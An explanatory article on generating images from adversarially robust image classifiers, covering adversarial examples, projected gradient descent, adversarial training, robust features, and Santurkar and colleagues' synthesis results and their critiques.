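# Generating images from robust classifiers, in one stage or two

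## What are adversarial examples, robust classifiers and robust features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it a label from a fixed list. It can also help to generate pictures. Someone picks a label and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a starting image to raise the classifier's score for that label. The result usually looks like noise with an ordinary classifier, but often looks like what the label describes with a robust classifier, which has learned to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Researchers use this effect to generate images and to study what a classifier has learned. One proposal generates images in two stages, with a strongly robust classifier supplying the coarse content and a less robust one then adding fine detail. Researchers discovered the effect through work on adversarial examples, a weakness of classifiers.

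### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each usually runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The classifier is a long formula that turns this list into one score per label, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights.

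Training means finding good weights. The training program feeds a labelled photograph to the classifier and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.01 for a probability of 99% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased a little. To lower the loss, the program slightly decreases the weights whose entries in the gradient are positive and slightly increases those whose entries are negative. Many such steps over many photographs produce a trained classifier.

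The same calculation works on the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has 150,528 entries, one for each number in the picture. It shows which numbers to raise or lower to change the loss fastest. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that the properties that make it easy to adjust a model to classify an image better also make it easy to adjust an image so that the model misclassifies it.

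### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes for deep networks by searching for the perturbation that maximised the network's error. They also found that the same perturbation could fool a different network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses much the same definition, describing a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change.

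The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a network then labeled the panda "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by starting with the simplest classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose an attacker changes each of n values by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph and a step of 1/255, that is about 590 times m, as much as switching 590 average pixel values from black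 to full brightness. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes of up to 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances to be vulnerable for the same reason.

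In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising, because ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural images and does not account for an adversary.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

A norm measures how slight a change is. The change, written δ, is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Its ℓ∞ norm is its largest single entry, ignoring signs. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If only two numbers in an image change, one by 0.3 and the other by −0.4, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.5. The budget, written ε, is the largest norm an attacker's change may have.

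An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas an ℓ2 limit allows either large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 1/255 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. For comparison, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives about 130 as the typical ℓ2 distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use for training and testing.

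The standard way to search inside a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step of size α. Under an ℓ∞ budget, move every value by α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Under an ℓ2 budget, scale the whole gradient to length 1 and add α times the result.
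4. If the image has left the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2, it means shrinking δ until its length is ε.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For the ℓ∞ case, with Π standing for the return to the budget in step 4, the update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL) ]

An attacker changes an image to increase the classifier's loss on the correct label. Generating an image of a particular class works the same way, except that the changes decrease the loss on that class.

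PGD can in principle get stuck at a mediocre answer, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. To test this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients is likely to do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. A claim of robustness based on PGD therefore rests on experiments with the attacks people have tried and is not a proof.

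### Adversarial training

A robust classifier is one whose predictions mostly survive changes up to a stated size. The usual way to get one is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from the worst change to each image that an attacker can find. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and Δ for the set of changes within the budget. E means the average over images and labels. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum. In practice, the training program repeatedly draws a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each to raise its loss as far as the budget allows, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The training budget, ε, is separate from the synthesis budget, which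 limits how far an image may move from its starting point when someone uses the trained classifier to make a picture.

The attack in the second step has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single gradient step, and on handwritten digits this cut a network's error rate against the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks had no resistance to PGD, because they had fitted only the narrow set of changes that the one-step method produces. The network also has to be large enough, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes returned the same label for every image.

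Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. For adversarial training, they used seven PGD steps of size 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their large network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These results date from 2017, when the method was new, but they illustrate two points that matter for image synthesis. Robustness is a matter of degree, since this "robust" network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

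### Robust and non-robust features

One explanation for that drawback is that adversarial training stops a classifier from using some of the useful information in an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, formalize this idea with definitions that later work, such as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), still uses. They consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average of its square) is 1.

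A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when it has the opposite sign.

A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, or a robust feature for short, if it still agrees with the label on average, by at least some positive γ, after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows to every image:

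E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

(Ilyas and colleagues write "inf", the greatest lower bound, where this formula has "min".)

A **useful, non-robust feature** passes the usefulness test for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness test for every γ ≥ 0. It helps the classifier on natural images, but an attacker can change an image so that the feature misleads the classifier.

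In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and returns its sign. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so a pattern no person would notice counts as much as an ear or a tail that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues argue from experiments that real photographs contain many useful non-robust features.

### A worked example with two features

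Suppose the input is two numbers, and the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The large feature, x₁, is +1 or −1 and matches the label's sign 85% of the time. The faint feature, x₂, is +0.05 or −0.05 and matches the label's sign 99% of the time. Whether one feature matches is independent of whether the other does. An attacker may shift each number by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget).

The large feature has variance 1, and its usefulness is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Multiplying the faint feature by 20 gives it variance 1 and a usefulness of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Under attack, the large feature's usefulness falls by 0.1 to 0.60, so it is robust. The faint feature's usefulness falls by 20 × 0.1 = 2 to −1.02, so it is useful but non-robust. The attack can reduce an unscaled value of +1 to 0.9 at worst, which is still positive, but it can change +0.05 to −0.05.

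Ordinary training minimises the logarithmic loss, which here gives weights of about 1.7 on x₁ and 92 on x₂. The faint feature, x₂, then shifts the score by 4.6 and the large feature, x₁, by only 1.7, so the faint feature decides every prediction, and accuracy is 99% without an attack. However, the attacker can shift the score by 0.1 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 92, or about 9.4. The score never favours the correct label by more than 6.3, so the attacker can make every prediction wrong.

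Under adversarial training, any nonzero weight w on the faint feature hurts the classifier, because it adds at most 0.05·|w| to the score in the right direction and the attacker subtracts 0.1·|w|. The best weight is therefore zero, so the classifier uses only the large feature.

| Training | Feature that decides | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | faint | 99% | 0% |
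| Adversarial | large | 85% | 85% |

No rule could exceed 85% accuracy under attack, because the attacker can always set x₂ to exactly 0, whatever its original value, leaving only x₁ informative. Whether the faint feature is robust depends on how far the attacker can shift each number. If the limit were only 0.04, +0.05 would stay positive, so the feature would be robust and a classifier could use it to keep its 99% accuracy under attack.

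The single faint feature with 99% accuracy simplifies a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). In that model, one large feature agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, and a great many faint features are each weakly correlated with the label under heavy noise. Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Any one of them is right about 51% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves each by 0.06 away from the label reverses the average. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learned from. The proof covers only their artificial data, so whether such a trade-off exists for photographs has to be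 tested by experiment.

### Two measures of generated images

Researchers commonly score generated images in two ways, both using a fixed, pretrained classifier called Inception. The Inception Score (IS) is high when Inception confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the images together cover many classes. Its scale depends on the dataset. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives 11.2 for the real training images of CIFAR-10 and 331.9 for those of ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart the averages and spreads of Inception's internal features are for generated and real images, and lower is better.

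## How does maximising a class score produce a picture?

In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues made raising class scores a general method for generating images. For each dataset they trained a robust classifier using ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network design, with its default settings. They left out the aids earlier researchers added to make such pictures look natural, such as penalties on noisy images or a second network that had learned what photographs look like.

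### The seed

PGD from a fixed starting point always gives the same result, so a program that started every picture of a dog from the same image would produce the same dog each time. Santurkar and colleagues therefore drew a new random starting image, or seed, for each picture. They fitted a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the training images of the class and sampled from it:

x₀ ~ N(μ_y, Σ_y)

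μ_y is the average of all the images in class y. The covariance matrix Σ_y records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Suppose photographs of cliffs tend to be blue at the top, and when one upper corner is bright, the other usually is too. A seed for "cliff" will then tend to have both properties.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, the covariance matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries (150,528 × 150,528). To make the computation manageable, Santurkar and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their width and height before fitting the Gaussian. This left 9,408 values per image and about 88.5 million entries in the matrix. They then enlarged each sampled seed to full size by repeating its pixels.

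A Gaussian captures only averages and pairwise relations, so the seeds are blurry and contain no distinct objects. But even before the classifier is used, they have the coarse colour and layout of a typical image in the class.

Scores for CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how much optimisation improves the images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports an IS of 3.64 and an FID of 117.62 for images drawn from one Gaussian per class, without optimisation. Santurkar and colleagues obtained an IS of 7.5 after optimising with a robust classifier, and *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports an FID of 60.90 for such images. Optimisation seems to roughly double the IS and halve the FID, but the experiments differ. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) explains that the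 unoptimised images came from a Gaussian fitted to only 200 coordinates per image. Their scores also cover only the samples that a standard classifier rated highest for each class.

### The optimisation

Given a seed x₀ and a target class y, Santurkar and colleagues look for the image

x = argmin L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

The image x has the lowest loss for class y among all images within the synthesis budget ε of the seed. PGD searches for it.

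*Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to the software library the researchers released, shows that the program uses the ℓ2 form of PGD, which scales the gradient to length 1. After each step, the program clips every pixel value to between 0 and 1.

The gradient contains more than the score of the target class. Write s_k for the score of class k and p_k for its probability. For the usual logarithmic loss, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

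−∇ₓL = (1 − p_y)·∇ₓs_y − Σ p_k·∇ₓs_k, summed over all classes k other than y

Suppose the target is "Norwich terrier" and the classifier gives it a probability of 60%, "Airedale" 30% and all other classes together 10%. The step then raises the Norwich terrier score with weight 0.4, lowers the Airedale score with weight 0.3 and lowers the remaining scores with a total weight of 0.1. The picture gains features of the target and loses features of the classes the classifier confuses with it.

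These weights shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. At a probability of 99%, the weight on the target is 0.01, and an ordinary gradient step would barely change the image. Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes this effect, so the image keeps changing at the same pace long after the target label's probability is high.

The gradient also depends on the current image, because in a deep network the effect of changing a pixel depends on the surrounding pixels. A dark patch in the seed may therefore become an eye in one picture and a shadow in another, which is why different seeds give different pictures. In a linear classifier, only the weights above would depend on the image, so every step would add a mixture of the same fixed templates, one per class.

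Zhu and colleagues tested whether it helps to lower the scores of the competing classes. Using a robust classifier for CIFAR-10, they generated ships by following the gradient of the full loss, and then by following only the gradient of the "ship" score. After comparing ten examples of each, they judged the pictures from the "ship" score alone to be better. They then changed the training so that the classifier also learned which images are likely to occur. The IS rose from 7.50 to 8.80, and the FID fell from 60.90 to 38.24. Both the training method and the synthesis rule were new, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to these gains.

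### How far the image moves

For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues trained the classifier with an ℓ2 budget of 3. For synthesis, they used a budget of 40 and took 60 steps of size 1. Dividing an ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, which is easier to picture. For 150,528 values, the divisor is about 388.

| | ℓ2 distance | RMS change per value (0–1 scale) | In steps of an 8-bit image (0–255) |
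|---|---|---|---|
| One synthesis step | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.7 |
| Training budget | 3 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Synthesis budget | 40 | 0.10 | 26 |

A change of 0.10 in every value is visible but moderate, though PGD need not spread the change evenly. If it changed only a tenth of the values, each could change by about 0.33. Even so, a distance of 40 is less than a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. The finished picture therefore stays much closer to its seed than two photographs usually are to each other, and it can keep much of the seed's colour and layout.

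Synthesis goes far beyond the range in which training made the classifier stable. Three synthesis steps can use up the training budget of 3. Synthesis has to go further because a change of that size, typically two brightness levels per value, is too faint to draw an animal. But adversarial training does not directly constrain how the classifier behaves at a distance of 40. It also used altered photographs, whereas synthesis starts from a blurry seed. Experiments show that the steps still add recognisable content this far out, and explaining why requires a closer look at the gradients of robust classifiers.

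The CIFAR-10 settings are more extreme. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the training budget of 0.5 is an RMS change of 0.009, about the same as for ImageNet. But the synthesis budget of 30 is an RMS change of 0.54, more than half of the full brightness range. Every possible image lies within a distance of 27.7 from uniform mid-grey, so a budget of 30 would exclude nothing if synthesis started there. Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps of size 0.5, which can cover at most 30, so the number of steps limits the change and the budget has no effect. On ImageNet, 60 steps of size 1 could cover 60, so the budget of 40 can matter if most steps point in similar directions.

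Santurkar and colleagues did not tune the training budgets carefully. They took the customary budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and scaled it roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, so the budget grows by a factor of 7, to 3.5. They used 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", and 3 for the full dataset. They found that the exact budget mattered little, since a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a budget of 1.0 gave almost the same results.

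### Scores against BigGAN

Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, then the leading image generator for ImageNet. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained each BigGAN model on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips. These are the scores that Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2019:

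| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet IS (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 |
| ImageNet FID (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 IS (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier achieved a better IS than BigGAN but a much worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods work. The classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples with a very large perturbation budget, and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. The IS is computed with another classifier, which is likely to assign the pictures to their target classes with high confidence, and this raises the score. A GAN learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones, which should help it match the statistics that the FID measures.

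This explanation is plausible, but Santurkar and colleagues did not test it, and it does not account for the CIFAR-10 results. The CIFAR-10 pictures are also adversarial examples, yet their IS is lower than BigGAN's and lower than the 8.4 of an older GAN. Santurkar and colleagues argue that their method benefits from harder datasets, because a classifier that must separate many similar classes has to learn finer features. That could explain why the method did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

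The variety of the pictures may also matter. Brock and colleagues note that the FID penalises a generator for making all its images within a class alike, whereas the IS does not. They could raise BigGAN's IS by making its random inputs less varied. If the robust classifier's pictures are rather similar within each class, its IS would suffer little and its FID more, but neither score shows how varied the pictures are.

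The comparison also mixes image sizes. The robust classifier's pictures were 224 by 224 pixels. BigGAN's IS of 233.1 is for images of 256 by 256 pixels, but its FID of 7.4 is for images of 128 by 128, where its IS was only 166.5. Brock and colleagues report an FID of 8.1 at 256 by 256, and the robust classifier's FID is still more than four times as high.

One anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, thought the pictures were nowhere near as good as BigGAN's and took their high IS as evidence against the IS. Another reviewer found many of the pictures very noisy and thought some looked like blends of several images. The FID supports these reviewers, and it is the safer guide here because the kind of confidence that adversarial examples produce raises the IS.

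BigGAN is no longer a demanding standard. *RIGID* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, lists FIDs of 2.80 and 2.91 for two later ImageNet generators, against 7.94 for BigGAN. Researchers are still interested in classifiers that can generate images, though. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), for example, aims to narrow the gaps between accuracy, robustness and image generation in a single model.

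The 2019 result is striking because the ImageNet classifier had never been trained to produce images and was only 45% accurate at classifying them. Evidently, a classifier can mislabel more than half of its photographs and still hold enough information about 1,000 classes to generate images with their features. The method does take a lot of computation, however. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps requires about eight gradient calculations for each weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. Each picture then takes 60 more gradient calculations, whereas a GAN produces an image in a single pass.

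### Other tasks

The same optimisation can edit an existing image. The user replaces the random seed with that image and, for some tasks, adds a term to the objective. Santurkar and colleagues used these settings:

| Task | Starting image | Synthesis budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | photograph with a blank patch | 21 | 720 of size 0.1 |
| Super-resolution, 7 times | enlarged CIFAR-10 image | 15 | 50 of size 1 |
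| Super-resolution, 8 times | enlarged photograph | 8 | 40 of size 1 |
| Translation between two classes | photograph of the other class | 60 | 80 of size 0.5 |

(For inpainting and super-resolution, the original tables appear to have the number of steps and the step size in each other's columns. The values above correct for this.)

**Inpainting** fills in a missing part of a picture. Santurkar and colleagues blanked out a patch 60 pixels wide at a random place in each photograph, setting it to the photograph's average colour. They then minimised

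L(x′, y) + λ·‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

Here x is the damaged photograph, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value, so the added term penalises only changes outside the patch, and the constant λ sets how heavily. The patch contains 10,800 values, about 7% of the image. If the whole budget of 21 went into the patch, the RMS change there would be about 0.20.

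The method needs the correct label, though Santurkar and colleagues note that the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged photograph. They call a failure "good" if the new content differs from the original but fits the rest of the image, and "bad" if a person can see at once that the content is wrong. Good failures are to be expected, since the objective rewards content typical of the class and contains no information about what the patch covered.

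**Super-resolution** turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. The program enlarges the small image by repeating pixels, and PGD then lowers the loss of the correct class while staying close to the enlarged version:

minimise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − ↑(x_L)‖ < ε

Here x_L is the small image and ↑ means enlargement. The budget must be small so the picture keeps its content. For the eightfold enlargement it was 8, an RMS change of about 0.02.

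Santurkar and colleagues shrank photographs from Restricted ImageNet by a factor of 8, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). This is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) on a 0–1 scale, where MSE is the average squared error per value. Their method scored 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that fills in new pixels smoothly from their neighbours. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but it is small, equivalent to an RMS error of roughly 0.084 instead of 0.086. Santurkar and colleagues emphasise instead that their images look much sharper, especially in the parts that matter for the class. The images are also visibly blocky, which the researchers attribute to the crude enlargement at the start. They expect a smoother starting image to help.

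**Feature painting** adds one chosen feature, such as grass or sky, to one part of an image. It raises a single value inside the network in place of a class score. The last layer of the classifier computes the class scores from a list of numbers, R(x), that the previous layer produces. To paint with component f of this list, Santurkar and colleagues maximised

R(x′)_f − λ·‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The mask m now marks the area that the user wants to paint. The penalty on changes outside that area may be important. Rohin Shah (2019), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes an interactive demonstration from related work by the same group, in which a "stripes" feature was supposed to affect only the animal in a picture. When he tried it, much of the background also became striped. A user also has to find out which component stands for which feature, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how the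 researchers had done this.

The user can also start from a drawing. Santurkar and colleagues took simple animal sketches by a graduate student with no art training and ran PGD towards the matching class. The resulting images kept the outlines of the sketches and gained fur, colour and other details. The sketch supplied the layout, which in ordinary generation comes from the Gaussian seed.

**Translation** changes a photograph of one kind of thing into another, such as a horse into a zebra. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier, with a training budget of 5, to tell horses from zebras, then changed each photograph to raise the probability of the other class. They did the same for apples and oranges and for summer and winter landscapes. A classifier needs only labelled photographs, so the training set did not need matched pairs, such as the same valley in both seasons. The method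 could also turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges using a classifier trained on all of ImageNet.

When Santurkar and colleagues trained the horse and zebra classifier with an ℓ∞ budget instead of an ℓ2 budget, translating zebras no longer produced plausible horses. The classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. The researchers argue that a task with only two classes can be too easy. If the background is enough to separate the classes, the classifier need not learn the animal's shape or coat, and the optimisation can add only what the classifier has learned. They suggest training on richer datasets and note that GANs also sometimes change the background instead of the object.

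Jalwana (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, obtained similar results using a different attack on robust classifiers for generation, inpainting and interactive editing. Shah, who described himself as a non-expert, guessed that the results of Santurkar and colleagues were probably not state of the art, but he still found it interesting that one simple method could do well on all of these tasks.

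### The missing comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues claim that robustness is what makes all of this possible. Their paper does not include the most direct test of that claim, running the same procedure with a standard classifier. Two NeurIPS reviewers asked for this comparison. The more critical of them pointed out that earlier researchers had made impressive pictures from standard classifiers, although they used additional techniques to suppress noise.

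In their published reply, Santurkar and colleagues agreed to narrow the paper's claims from "computer vision" to image synthesis for a given class. The critical reviewer was sympathetic to some of their arguments but still objected to the seed. Santurkar and colleagues had started from a Gaussian fitted to each class instead of plain random noise, and the reviewer was confident that this had improved the pictures. Without an experiment that changes only the seed, or only the classifier, nobody can tell how much each contributes. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the evidence extensive and conclusive, but also recommended adding results from a non-robust network.

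The objection is strongest for generation, where the seed contains information about the target class. It is weaker for translation, which starts from a photograph of a different class, so any stripes added to a horse must come from the classifier. In a separate demonstration on Restricted ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues also started from ordinary photographs and ran 500 steps towards other classes, with a budget of 300. The results resembled the new classes, so a robust classifier can supply recognisable content without a helpful seed. Whether a standard classifier could do the same depends on how its gradients differ from those of a robust one.

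## Why do robust classifiers give recognisable pictures and ordinary ones noise?

The gradients of robust and standard classifiers look different even before anyone uses them to generate images. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of individual photographs and displayed it as an image, after only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The gradients of standard classifiers looked like noise, while those of robust classifiers followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice.

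They then used PGD to raise the loss on the correct label, starting from test photographs. They used the same budget for every classifier, and it was much larger than the training budgets. With a standard classifier, the photograph turned into a noisy version of itself, while with a robust one it often turned into something that people could take for a picture of another class. Blending the original and final images in varying proportions also gave plausible intermediate pictures. The 2019 synthesis paper lacked this kind of comparison, although the evidence here consists of example pictures, without scores.

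Researchers say a model has perceptually aligned gradients when following its gradient on the pixels adds content that people recognise as the target class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that earlier papers used the term for different things. Some meant a single gradient that highlights the relevant parts of a photograph, and others meant a long series of steps that produces a new picture. The long series is harder to explain because it leads far from the classifier's training photographs.

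### What the size of the change explains

A simple argument explains part of the difference. If a classifier's prediction stays the same under every change of size up to ε, an attack must make a larger change to alter it. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the target class's by m, and the gradient of this difference has length g. A short step of length r against the gradient reduces the difference by about g·r, so changing the prediction takes a distance of roughly m/g. Robust training makes g small compared with m, so an attack must change the image enough to be visible.

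But the size of the change alone cannot explain why robust classifiers give recognisable pictures and standard ones give noise. An ℓ2 change of 40 to an ImageNet photograph could consist only of grain, through which people would still recognise the original. In the comparison by Tsipras and colleagues, PGD could move the image just as far with a standard classifier, and it still produced noise.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that robust training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so it depends on the same things as human vision. They describe their experiments as exploratory. Their suggestion explains why faint patterns lose their influence, as the faint feature did in the two-feature worked example, but not why strong grain, far outside the training budget, has so little influence.

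### Is adversarial training necessary?

If the effect depended on adversarial training in particular, other ways of making a classifier robust would not produce it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested one alternative, randomised smoothing. It takes an existing network f, adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the outputs:

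f̂(x) = E[ f(x + z) ], with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. A theorem guarantees that the averaged prediction stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. A program can average over only a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. A larger σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with σ = 0.5. Starting from photographs, they ran PGD towards chosen classes with a synthesis budget of 40. At each step they averaged the gradient of the target class's score over 20 noisy copies of the image and followed that average. They also made pictures with a standard network and an adversarially trained one, using the same budget. Pictures from both robust networks gained coherent features of the target class, but those from the standard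 network did not.

They also generated pictures from Gaussian seeds, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. The results resembled the target classes but were often incoherent as a whole. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues compared noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. PGD tended to scatter features of the target class across the image when the noise was low, and to produce a single, coherent object when it was high.

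A likely reason is that noise hides small patterns. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical size of 0.5 along any one direction, so a fixed pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 is hard to detect, while one with a norm of 40 stands out by 80 standard deviations. With a higher σ, a pattern must be larger to be useful. Large patterns remain detectable even though the noise in a 224 by 224 colour image has a total norm of about 194, more than the typical distance between two photographs, because that noise is spread over 150,528 directions.

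These results show that the effect does not require an adversary during training. But the network in the main experiments had learned from noisy images, so averaging an ordinary network may not be enough. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that training on noise produces a crude version of the effect even without averaging over noisy copies. They trained three ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images, with noise levels of 8, 16 and 24 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and used each to generate pictures. Objects were hard to recognise at 8, the shape of a ship was visible at 16, and cars, birds and ships were clearly recognisable at 24, though the quality was modest. The three classifiers were almost equally accurate on unaltered images.

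### The energy account

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of both adversarial training and noise through energy, a term that machine learning borrowed from physics. An energy-based model gives every image a number, E(x), and treats images with low energy as probable:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any classifier's scores, s_k, can define two energies:

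E(x, y) = −s_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σ exp(s_k(x)), summed over all classes k

The joint energy, E(x, y), is low when the image and the label fit together. The marginal energy, E(x), is meant to be low when the image is plausible, whatever its label. The usual classification loss is the difference between them:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Suppose there are three classes with scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. The joint energy is −5, the marginal energy is about −5.07, and the loss is 0.07, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. If every score rises by 10, both energies fall by 10, but the probability and the loss stay the same. A classifier can therefore have a very low loss without giving real images lower energy than noise, so the image model that the formula derives from it may be poor.

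According to Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training improves the model as a side effect. The attack searches for a nearby image with a higher loss, and such images usually have a higher joint energy. The weight update then lowers the joint energy of that image. Zhu and colleagues measured both changes over 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and found this pattern throughout. Repeating the two steps should create a wide region of low energy around each real image, which PGD can reach by descending from a seed. Adding random noise also produces high-energy images, but less efficiently, which would explain why the noise has to be stronger.

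They plotted the joint energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph. For the standard classifier, the energy changed sharply and was lowest some distance from the photograph, so descending the energy would lead away from it. For the robust classifier, the energy was lower and smoother near the photograph. The plot covers only one image and two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

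They also measured how well the slope of the energy matches the direction in which real images become more probable. Lower scores are better, and the standard classifier scored 6.97, the adversarially trained one 2.83 and a classifier trained by their own method 0.023. But with their formula, a completely flat energy would score exactly 0, even though it couldn't be used to generate anything, and a perfect match would score below 0. The scores may have fallen only because the energy became flatter.

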